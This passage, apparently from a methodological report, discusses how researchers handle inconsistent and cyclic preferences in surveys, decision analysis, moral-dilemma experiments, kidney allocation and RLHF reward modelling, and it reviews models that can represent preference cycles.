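The first two repairs tie because each reverses one answer. Counting avoids the tie by producing a compromise between them, but that compromise contradicts two of the respondent's answers.

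In *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021) prompted people who switched more than once to revise their choices. The prompt reduced multiple switching and improved the quality of decisions. They also found evidence that people misunderstand the price list task, and that people who switch only once can also make poor decisions.

That last finding counts against forcing everyone to switch once, which many researchers do by asking only for the row where the respondent wants to switch. The software then records a consistent answer even from people who haven't understood the question, and the researcher loses the only sign of their confusion. Dropping respondents who switch more than once also leaves confused single switchers in the data. Prompting respondents to revise inconsistent answers keeps them in the sample and records who needed the prompt,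 but they can satisfy it by changing whichever answer is quickest to change.

Analysts can instead leave the answers unchanged and model the errors. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann randomise how the list appears and fit a model with response error. In a choice experiment in South Africa, they found that question order affected the answers enough to distort the conclusions. A prompt or a forced switch would not have revealed this, because respondents influenced by the order may still switch exactly once.

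### The consistency ratio

Decision analysts often ask *how much* more important one thing is than another, which allows contradictions of degree as well as of order. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, an expert compares criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The analyst puts the answers in a matrix, with each one's reciprocal on the other side of the diagonal. The weights *w* are the solution of

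*Mw* = *λw*,

where *M* is the matrix and *λ* is the largest number for which a solution exists.

If the expert says that A is twice as important as B, and B twice as important as C, then consistency requires A to be four times as important as C. When every judgment fits in this way, *λ* equals *n*, the number of criteria. Otherwise it is larger, and Saaty used the excess to measure inconsistency:

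consistency index = (*λ* − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / average index of random matrices

The average for random judgments is about 0.58 for three criteria and 1.12 for five. Saaty recommended that experts reconsider their judgments if the ratio exceeds 0.10. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and Saaty later suggested stricter ones for small matrices.

Now suppose the expert says that A is twice as important as B, B twice as important as C, and C twice as important as A:

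| | A | B | C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |

All three rows have the same total, so equal weights of one third solve the equation, with *λ* = 3.5. The consistency index is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and the ratio is 0.25 / 0.58, or about 0.43. An expert who had called all three criteria equally important would get the same weights with a ratio of zero, but this expert never reported indifference between any two of them.

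The ratio gives a clear warning here, but it doesn't track cycles reliably. Suppose the expert adds two more criteria, D and E, and compares them with each other and with A, B and C with perfect consistency. The cycle is still there, but *λ* is now about 5.31 and the ratio is only 0.07, which passes. An expert can also fail without any cycle. If she considers A five times as important as B, and B five times as important as C, she should rate A at 25 times C. But the scale stops at 9, and an answer of 9 gives a ratio of 0.101, which fails. An analyst who cares about order should therefore look for cycles directly.

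When a matrix fails the consistency test, the analyst can return it to the expert or let an algorithm adjust it. In 1999, Xu Zeshui and Wei Cuiping proposed an algorithm that repeatedly moves every judgment part of the way towards the ratio of the computed weights until the matrix passes. In the example, the weights are equal, so each 2 shrinks towards 1. The algorithm stops at about 1.4, when the consistency ratio falls just below 0.10. The weights are unchanged, and the judgments still form a cycle in which A is 1.4 times as important as B, B is 1.4 times as important as C, and C is 1.4 times as important as A.

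If the analyst returns the matrix, the expert might decide that ranking C over A was a mistake and that A is four times as important as C. The ratio then drops to zero, and the weights for A, B and C become 57, 29 and 14 percent. As with the kidney answers, correcting either of the other two judgments instead would put a different option first, and an algorithm has no basis for choosing among the three corrections.

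With a larger matrix and one judgment far out of line with the rest, automatic adjustment has more information to use and may well find the correction the expert would have made. To test this, a researcher could adjust some experts' matrices automatically, return the same matrices to the experts to revise, and later ask them which weights they endorse. The consistency ratio can't measure success, because the algorithm runs until the ratio is low enough.

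### Letting the person choose among the smallest repairs

In 2003, Vincent Mousseau and colleagues published a procedure for resolving inconsistent preferences in models that evaluate options on several weighted criteria. The person makes statements about the weights, or about how the model should evaluate particular options, and each statement becomes a constraint on the model. If no set of weights satisfies all the constraints, the program looks for the smallest set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent. It then excludes that set and any larger set containing it, and searches again. The person chooses which set to give up from the resulting list.

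Suppose a member of a transplant committee makes four statements about how to rank kidney patients:

1. Age matters more than waiting time.
2. Waiting time matters more than expected years of life.
3. Expected years of life matter more than age.
4. Age should carry at least 40 percent of the total weight.

The first three statements form a cycle. The program offers the committee member three ways to resolve the conflict: drop statement 2, drop statement 3, or drop both 1 and 4. Dropping only statement 1 would make age the least important of the three criteria. Age could then carry at most a third of the weight, which would conflict with statement 4.

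A rule that minimised the number of changes would always exclude the last option, even though the committee member may want it, for example if both statements came from the same overestimate of how much age should count. The procedure also improves on showing someone all their answers and asking what is wrong, because it identifies the statements that conflict. The 140 people in Hong Kong who left their contradictions in place might have noticed them with this help, though pointing out a conflict also puts more pressure on people to remove it.

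Many statements can produce a long list of repairs, and a tired respondent may take the first one offered, so the order of the list can affect the result. The procedure also assumes that the respondent must give up at least one statement. A committee member who stands by all four statements needs a way to say so, and the analyst would then have to change the model.

### Correcting answers by formula

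In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using formulas to correct people's answers for known biases when the analyst cannot hold interactive sessions to deal with them. They accepted expected utility theory as the standard for good decisions, and prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, as a description of how people actually choose.

One of the methods they corrected asks people to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. In a health survey, the respondent might compare living in some health state with a treatment that gives full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them. If the respondent is indifferent at *p* = 0.90, expected utility theory gives the state a value of 0.90. According to prospect theory, however, people see death as a loss from their current state, give losses extra weight, and treat small probabilities as larger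 than they are. The corrected value is

*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / [*w*⁺(*p*) + *λw*⁻(1 − *p*)],

where *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ convert probabilities of gains and losses into the weight people give them, and *λ* now stands for the extra weight on losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's published estimates, a 90 percent chance of a gain counts as 0.71, a 10 percent chance of a loss counts as 0.17, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. The corrected value is then 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or about 0.65.

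A fall from 0.90 to 0.65 is far larger than any change that flagging made to the Hong Kong value set. At 0.65, a year of treatment that restores full health would gain 0.35 quality-adjusted life years instead of 0.10. In their own experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the correction removed the discrepancies between two ways of eliciting the same values, which is good evidence that it captured a real bias in the group.

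The corrected number is weaker evidence about any one person, because the formula applies the same estimates to everyone. If a respondent weighs gains and losses equally, the formula replaces an accurate answer with a wrong one. The formula also can't reorder misplaced states. A higher *p* always gives a higher *u*, so someone who valued a worse state above a better one will still do so after the correction. Anyone who rejects expected utility as a standard has no reason to accept the corrected number, so Infante and colleagues' objection to preference purification applies here too.

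### What each practice costs

| Practice | Time and money | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents flag their own answers | Two extra minutes for those who used it in Hong Kong | 3 to 11 percent of answers |
| Checks on interviewers | Training, monitoring and some dismissals | All the data from an interviewer who fails |
| Deleting respondents | Almost nothing, unless the study replaces them | 28 percent of respondents in the transplant study |
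| Prompting on a price list | A further look at the list for those who switch more than once | None, if the researcher keeps the first answers |
| Forcing a single switch | Saves time | Signs that a respondent is confused |
| Returning a matrix to the expert | More of the expert's time | None, if the analyst keeps the first matrix |
| Adjusting a matrix automatically | Almost nothing | The expert's reasons for the original judgments |
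| Choosing among minimal repairs | Software and the person's attention | The statements the person drops |
| Correcting by formula | Almost nothing | Differences between people in how biased they are |

Deleting respondents with inconsistent preferences discards interviews the study has already paid for. Garratt and colleagues gave each interviewer two and a half days of training and required ten practice interviews, and respondents received the equivalent of €30. The average interview in Hong Kong took 40 minutes. At that length, replacing 28 percent of respondents in a study with 1,000 face-to-face interviews would take about 187 more hours of interviewing, while spending two minutes flagging inconsistencies with every respondent would take about 33.

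## Contradictory moral judgments

Most of the experiments with lotteries, price lists and health states concern what people want for themselves. Three preferences that form a cycle violate transitivity whatever the options are, but two moral verdicts contradict each other only if some principle requires the same answer in both cases. People judging what someone ought to do may instead hold that each case deserves its own answer.

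Suppose someone would divert a runaway train onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of several, but would not drop a man in front of the train to stop it. Both acts kill one person to save more, so anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters has to treat them alike. But according to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a side effect of saving others can be permissible, while using a person's death as the means is not. Someone who accepts the doctrine can approve of diverting the train and reject dropping the man without contradiction. A researcher who changes one of these answers to make them consistent is therefore choosing a moral theory for the respondent.

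### Two dilemmas at once

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) tested what people do when they have to consider two ways of killing one person to save others together. They randomly assigned 300 people to three groups. The first read that an empty boxcar was about to kill three workmen, and that a switch would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. The second read that the boxcar was about to kill five, and that a switch would drop a large man through a trapdoor into its path, killing him but saving the five. The third faced both emergencies at once, with time to flip only one switch.

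Each of the third group's options fits a different principle. Dropping the man saves the most lives, diverting the boxcar avoids using anyone's death as a means, and doing nothing avoids causing harm at all. A second experiment repeated the first, asking some people what they would do and others what they should do. The table gives the percentage who chose each act:

| | Divert, seen alone | Drop, seen alone | Both seen: drop | Both seen: divert | Both seen: neither |
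|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (would) | 76 | 41 | 45 | 18 | 37 |
| Second experiment (would) | 88 | 41 | 43 | 23 | 34 |
| Second experiment (should) | 73 | 38 | 46 | 19 | 36 |

Support for diverting fell by more than the addition of a third option can explain. In the first experiment, 75.5 percent would divert and 59 percent would refuse to drop. If the groups were alike, at least 34.5 percent of people must have held both views. Anyone who kept to both would divert when facing the two emergencies together, but only 18 percent of people diverted. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at least 46 and 35 percent, compared with the 23 and 19 percent who diverted.

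A person who answered in line with these totals would rank the options in a cycle: diverting over doing nothing, doing nothing over dropping, and dropping over diverting. But different people answered each version, so the experiments do not show that any individual had such a cycle, and nobody saw a contradiction in their own answers. The experiments measured how much people's verdict on one case depends on which other case they are shown.

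Barak-Corren and her co-authors also asked people in the third group what they would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. In a third experiment, 330 people rated how moral the acts were. When each act was seen alone, diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0. People who compared the two directly leaned towards dropping by only 0.45 points on a scale running five points in each direction. The reversal is much weaker in these ratings than in the choices.

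Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who notice a conflict look for a principle they can put into words. Few people can state the doctrine of double effect. The two principles that come more easily, saving the most lives and never causing harm, give opposite answers here, and the researchers warn that people may split into "two opposite hardline camps". If they are right, considering cases together favours the judgment that is easiest to justify, even if it isn't the better one. They also review earlier studies in which people found diverting less acceptable after judging a case in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge. The order of cases in a survey could therefore affect which consistent position people end up with.

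Reflection also does not always lead people to favor saving more lives. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

### One case against a principle

Many people agree that in life-or-death situations one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. Nearly everyone also thinks it wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Horne, Powell and Hummel tested whether judging the transplant case would weaken people's belief in the principle in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015).

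Participants judged a series of stories, most of them unrelated. One group read the transplant case last, while a control group read something else. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made the rating hard to remember. About six hours later, those who came back rated their agreement again.

In the first experiment, people who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 after the delay. The second experiment added groups who rated the principle only once, hours later. If one person is picked at random from each group, the control participant agrees more strongly 82 percent of the time in the immediate ratings and 80 percent in the later ones. Among people who rated the principle only once, the figure was 67 percent, where 50 would mean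 no effect. These people had given no earlier rating, so a wish to look consistent with one cannot explain the result.

Only 67 of 195 people returned in the first experiment and 120 of 373 in the second. Their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who dropped out, but a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. Some participants may also have realised that "whatever means necessary" includes killing a patient, in which case they would have learned what the sentence covers without changing what they believe.

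In this experiment, people adjusted the principle and kept their verdict on the case. They could not do the reverse, because they judged the case first and never returned to it. In the trolley experiments, people seem to have settled on a principle and changed their answer about diverting. People may give up whichever judgment they hold less firmly, which would explain both results. Hardly anyone is willing to kill the transplant patient, whereas about a quarter of people in the first trolley experiment would not divert the boxcar even when they saw that case alone.

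Imputing a consistent set of moral views is risky when people's verdicts conflict with their stated principles. An algorithm that took the stated principle as fixed would record Horne and colleagues' participants as approving of killing the patient. If it took the verdicts as fixed, it would discard a principle that most of them still partly believe. The strength of each judgment matters, but yes-or-no answers don't record it.

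### The same kidney question on another day

Imputing one stable ordering also assumes that people would give much the same answers next week. Boerstler and colleagues, who found that answers to controversial kidney choices changed 10 to 18 percent of the time, analysed 52 people in the larger of their two studies. Those participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session. Six pairs came up twice in every session, including this one:

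| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years waited | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 53 percent of all choices. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86 percent of the time. For the three easy pairs, the figure was at least 99 percent. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

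Moral judgments were not unusually unstable compared with other choices. Based on the published averages and spreads, two answers by the same person to a hard kidney pair would match about 80 percent of the time. When Benjamin and colleagues' students faced the same retirement plans again weeks later, 72.5 percent of their first choices matched. But the kidney sessions were closer together, which probably raised the kidney match rate.

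After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time for every repeated pair, yet many chose differently when the same pair came up again. Asking "are you sure?" immediately is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the question later. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, as one would expect if the decision was close. For the pair above, these departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

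Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80 percent of the time. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so the researchers also simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule without error. Predictions for these simulated respondents matched only 88 to 89 percent of the time, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency came from having too little data.

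Models of two different people agreed 73 to 75 percent of the time, so people seemed to resemble themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. This comparison probably understates the difference, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, and more data makes a model less noisy, which raises agreement.

A single survey is enough for easy pairs, but the order imputed for hard ones may depend on the day of the survey. If someone gives their usual answer to each of three hard questions 86 percent of the time, one survey will record all three usual answers only about 64 percent of the time, assuming the departures are independent. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's kidney judgments repeatedly over time, so that a model reflects deeply held views and not passing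 ones. Repetition averages out wavering, but it can also average together the views someone held before and after changing their mind for a good reason.

### Reasons that scores leave out

Interviews can reveal such changes. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 people who were given two of Boerstler and colleagues' hard comparisons and asked for their reasons. They split 14 to 6 on one comparison and 12 to 8 on the other.

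Half of them used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple weights. One treated dependents as a yes-or-no question, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others counted dependents only when the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. A linear model with one fixed weight per feature can't represent any of these rules. An analyst can add a term that lets the importance of dependents vary with the patient's age, but only after learning that someone reasons that way.

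Interviewees also used the same fact for different reasons. Some considered past drinking because it might predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. These two groups will often choose the same patient. They may disagree about someone who drank heavily for years and then recovered, and a model fitted to their earlier choices would not have shown the difference in their reasons.

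Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. An algorithm that pooled this person's answers would count this considered change as response error. Six interviewees lacked confidence in their judgments, some because they wanted more information about the patients. People who fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days will give different answers even if their values stay the same. Supplying the missing information would fix this.

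Many interviewees thought that weighing up features described their reasoning best, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Asking people to write down their own formula is therefore not an easy alternative to inferring one. Twenty interviews cannot show how common each way of reasoning is.

### Turning judgments into weights for a kidney exchange

Researchers had already built a system that infers the weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* reports surveys from 2016 and 2017 and is an early example of analyst repair of moral judgments. In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant, and the researchers wanted public judgments to break ties between sets.

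The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy ought to consider, and kept the three most popular kinds. They used these to define eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers pooled the 8,092 pairwise answers from the main survey and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to score each profile. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

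Pooling the answers imposes one ordering on all respondents. The model treats a respondent who contradicts herself the same way as two respondents who disagree, although she may want to revise an answer and they may have different values.

The researchers then ran 20 simulations of five years of matching. About 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the new weights, but with the weights, patients with the highest-scoring profile found one nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. The weights mainly affected patients whose own or donor's blood type made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed.

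The imputed order therefore decided who benefited, even though the system used it only to break ties. Accurate gaps between scores will not help if an analyst gets the order wrong. The researchers called the system a proof of concept and did not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They thought that would need input from patients, donors and doctors.

A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), preserves some of the disagreement between people. It estimates how preferences vary across the population and draws weights from that distribution for each round of matching, rather than using one fixed set. Less common views therefore sometimes determine who gets a kidney. But each draw still ranks all the patients, so any cycle in a respondent's own preferences is still lost.

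### Letting participants choose the model

Respondents in these kidney studies did not get to accept or reject the model of their judgments. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) added that step in *WeBuildAI*, for a service that delivers donated food and must decide which charity gets each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff took part. The decision requires balancing efficiency, such as a short drive for the volunteer, against fairness to organisations with greater need.

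Each participant built two models. A program learned the first from their choices between pairs of organisations, and they wrote the rules for the second themselves. The researchers showed participants how both models worked and asked which one better represented their views. Most chose the learned model. For each donation, the chosen models then voted on the participants' behalf.

A learned model might appeal because, as the kidney interviews suggest, people can often make a trade-off that they cannot express as a number. A written rule has a different advantage, because it records what a person is prepared to defend and is not affected by a careless answer. Someone whose comparisons contradict one another can use the rule to check which answers they stand by.

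Lee and colleagues' procedure falls between self-revision and analyst repair. An algorithm resolves the contradictions, but the person sees the resulting model and can choose an alternative. This gives participants more say than the kidney exchange survey did, although they approve a whole model and not each answer it overrules. A participant might endorse the model in general and still object to how it ranks a particular pair. If both models give every organisation a score, neither can represent a person who wants to keep a cycle in their preferences.

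Newer research has concentrated on the models. In 2025, Cousins and colleagues, who criticised linear models for missing threshold rules, proposed that a model should process and compare each feature before combining the results. Such a model can represent someone who ignores small differences in age. But a model that reproduces the ten-year rule behind the kidney cycle will also reproduce the cycle, which doesn't help a hospital that needs a single order.

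*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how large language models and people choose who should receive a kidney. The models rarely used an option such as flipping a coin, even when people were undecided. Anyone who used such a model to fill in missing human judgments would therefore get firm answers about pairs of patients that many people can't decide between.

### Whether moral consistency is worth having

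A person can always resolve a conflict between two moral judgments by giving up the better one. Someone who is right to oppose killing the transplant patient could become consistent by deciding that the killing is acceptable, but their views would then be worse.

Suppose a person accepts a principle and a verdict that conflict, and exactly one of them is correct. Before revising, they are right about one of the two. Giving up the mistaken one makes them right about both, and giving up the correct one makes them wrong about both. If they give up the mistaken one with probability *q*, they will be right about 2*q* judgments on average. Choosing at random leaves that average at one, so revision improves their views on average only if they identify the mistake more than half the time.

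The usual reply is that two judgments that truly contradict each other cannot both be right, so the person has a reason to review them. This is correct, but it doesn't support any particular revision. The review may even show that the two judgments never conflicted, because the person rejects the principle that connected them or notices a relevant difference between the cases.

Tsay, Barak-Corren and colleagues, writing for managers, give practical arguments for considering decisions together. They expect consistent decisions to change less with each new piece of information and to be easier to defend against criticism. Both are advantages for a hospital that has to explain its policy to patients, although a consistently wrong policy would have them too.

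The strongest evidence for consistency comes from decisions with an independent standard. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe experiments by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman in which people chose someone to do a task. When they assessed candidates one at a time, they favoured men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones. When they compared candidates side by side, they chose by past performance. Here *q* is probably high, since most people would agree that the candidate's sex was the wrong basis for choosing. The trolley cases have no such standard, and people who compare them may adopt the principle they can state most easily.

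Among philosophers, generalists trust the principle by default, while particularists trust the verdict on the case. Lerner and Leslie (2013) argue against generalism on the grounds that people use general statements loosely. People often accept that all ducks lay eggs, although only female ducks do. If they accept moral principles just as loosely, those who agree that one should "always" save the most lives may mean it only as a rule of thumb, and the transplant case is a reason to add an exception. The argument weakens the automatic preference for principles, but it does not show that every verdict is reliable, since the people who favoured men for mathematical tasks were also judging particular cases.

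A researcher who wants people to review their moral judgments should therefore let them change either verdict, change the principle, or explain why the cases differ. Varying the order of the cases would show whether the outcome depends on which came first, and repeating the questions on another day would show whether the revision lasts. If someone gives the same verdict on one case every time but wavers on the other, the wavering verdict is the natural one to review first, though the steady verdict could still be a prejudice.

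## Reward models trained on intransitive human comparisons

The kidney exchange researchers turned thousands of pairwise judgments into one score per patient profile. AI developers do much the same on a far larger scale when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay annotators to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which can score any response, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher.

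### How training absorbs a cycle

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number, *r*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard approach, which treats *r* as the response's score in the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Because the network computes *r* from the text, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

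Suppose the labels for one prompt are A over B, B over C and C over A, and the three responses start with equal scores. Each label raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, so the changes cancel out and the scores stay equal, as they did for the three kidney patients. The developer sees only a slightly higher average error, which looks the same as ordinary noise. Training has therefore carried out analyst repair without any analyst choosing it or the annotators seeing it.

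In practice the scores may not stay equal, because the network also learns from other prompts. If annotators favoured longer responses elsewhere, the longest of the three may score highest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped some preference labels before training reward models on them. Swapping half of the labels removed all information about what people preferred, yet the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. So the winner of a cycle may depend on a feature unrelated to the three comparisons.

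Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that this method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also averages cycles away.

### Majority cycles

A cycle in pooled data doesn't require an inconsistent person. Suppose three annotators each have a consistent ranking of the same three responses:

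| Annotator | Ranking | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. Showing the annotators their own answers would not remove the cycle, because none of them has made an error or been inconsistent.

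*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates how often majority preferences could form a cycle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But real annotators agree about a lot, and a cycle among mediocre responses doesn't affect which response is best overall.

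Whether a majority cycle needs repairing depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators may extend the designers' own judgments, provide evidence, or have authority over what the system does. If they are providing evidence about which response is most accurate, a cycle means some of the evidence is misleading. If they have authority, the cycle is the result of the vote, and any repair overrules a majority.

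Developers usually can't tell the two sources of cycles apart, because they typically collect few comparisons per prompt and give each pair to a single annotator. If a developer assigns each pair in the table to one of the three annotators at random, the labels will form a cycle one time in three, even though every annotator is consistent. Annotators who all share one ranking but err a third of the time would produce a cycle 22 percent of the time, and the developer couldn't distinguish the two cases from three labels with no repeats.

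Having the same person compare all three pairs would help, since none of these annotators would then produce a cycle. According to Raheja and Pochhi, Qin and colleagues showed that the different types of annotator in a group can be identified from rankings of three or more responses but not from comparisons of two. Existing data rarely allow such checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that in widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) adds that very few public datasets have more than one annotation per sample.

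### How often human comparisons form cycles

The best available figure on intransitivity comes from *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which examined a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of the same text. The paper sampled groups of five summaries and found a cycle in only 1.6 percent of them. However, a cycle can appear only if annotators compared every pair in it. Five summaries form ten pairs, and this dataset averages about six comparisons per text.

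When Liu and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels at random, the share of groups with a cycle rose from 1.6 to 12.4 percent. If annotators had compared every pair and agreed on one order, the same flipping would have produced a cycle in about 45 percent of groups. Because missing comparisons can hide cycles, the original 1.6 percent probably understates the true rate by a wide margin. That figure also pools different annotators, so it doesn't measure how often one person gave cyclic answers.

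Outside AI, *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons* (2014) reports two experiments that combined several people's answers to each question. There were 2.9 contradictory cycles per 100 questions in one experiment and 2.2 in the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

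Repeated judgments suggest that individual annotators would often produce cycles if developers asked them to compare every pair of responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. If all the changes were independent errors, the error rate would be about 20 percent, and someone with a consistent order would give cyclic answers for about 16 percent of sets of three responses. This estimate is far above 1.6 percent, though ten people are too few to make it precise.

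Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings. When the same annotator rated two nearly identical exchanges in the PRISM dataset, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases. One person rated the same greeting and polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone had given identical exchanges very different ratings, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable preference. In those 25 cases, asking the annotator again would probably produce another arbitrary number.

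### Cycles among AI judges

Developers increasingly have language models make the comparisons, and researchers have measured cycles in these judgments more often than in human ones. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 percent. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, but they count every response that belongs to a cycle. If a question has seven responses, one reversed judgment between the best and the worst can put all seven in a cycle.

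Newer models have replaced all of these, and cycles may now be rarer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared the choices of 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones (correlation −0.67), though part of that trend came from models that favoured options in a particular position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a mix of several consistent orderings, like those of a group of people who disagree, can explain cycles in a single model's pooled answers.

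None of these rates can substitute for the missing human rates, because an AI judge's cycles may come from the order of the responses in the prompt or from switching between standards. Both factors may affect human annotators to a different degree.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A model that scores responses one at a time can't represent a cycle of preferences, so researchers have developed models that score pairs. The simplest of these models read both responses together, which becomes slow when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 readings, while scoring each response separately takes 64.

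The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by giving each response a position. In the simplest version, the positions lie on a circle, and a response beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. Kidney patients A, B and C, spaced evenly around the circle, then form a cycle. But patient D, who beats all three, can't be placed on the circle, because at least one of them would always be less than half a turn behind D and would therefore beat D.

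Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions makes room for D in this example but can't solve the problem in general. For any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an option that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

log-odds of A over B = *r*(A) − *r*(B) + *c*(A, B),

where *c*(B, A) = −*c*(A, B). D can now have a high score while A, B and C keep their cycle. This is the same kind of separation that HodgeRank makes, in a form that a neural network can learn from text.

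In the earlier 8-8-6 example, A beat B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beat C in 8 and C beat A in 6. Scores alone cannot reproduce all three percentages, but scores of 0.33, 0 and −0.33 combined with a cyclic part of 1.06 per comparison can.

Huang and colleagues tested their model on artificial data that mixed a hierarchy with cycles, and it learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. This shows that the model can learn cycles when the data contain them. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, it improved a small language model's results by 1.23 percent. That gain is weaker evidence that cycles in human preferences matter, since a more flexible model might do slightly better for other reasons.

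### Nash learning from human feedback

If a developer keeps a cycle in the comparisons, no response has the highest score, but the chatbot still has to choose a response. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the choice as a game. Two players each pick a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a random mix of responses that no opponent can beat more than half the time. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is always to give that response.

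In the 8-8-6 example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. With the same margins as in the HodgeRank calculation (0.3, 0.3 and 0.1), the mix breaks even against each response if:

- Against A: 0.1*c* = 0.3*b*
- Against B: 0.3*a* = 0.3*c*
- Against C: 0.3*b* = 0.1*a*

So *a* = *c* = 3*b*, and the chatbot should give A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7. C appears as often as A, even though A has the highest Bradley-Terry score and C has the lowest.

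The mix uses information that the scores lose. A chatbot that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C in six judgments out of ten, whereas the mix doesn't lose to either. It also makes sense when three consistent annotators produce a majority cycle, because each response then appears a third of the time and each annotator gets their favourite equally often.

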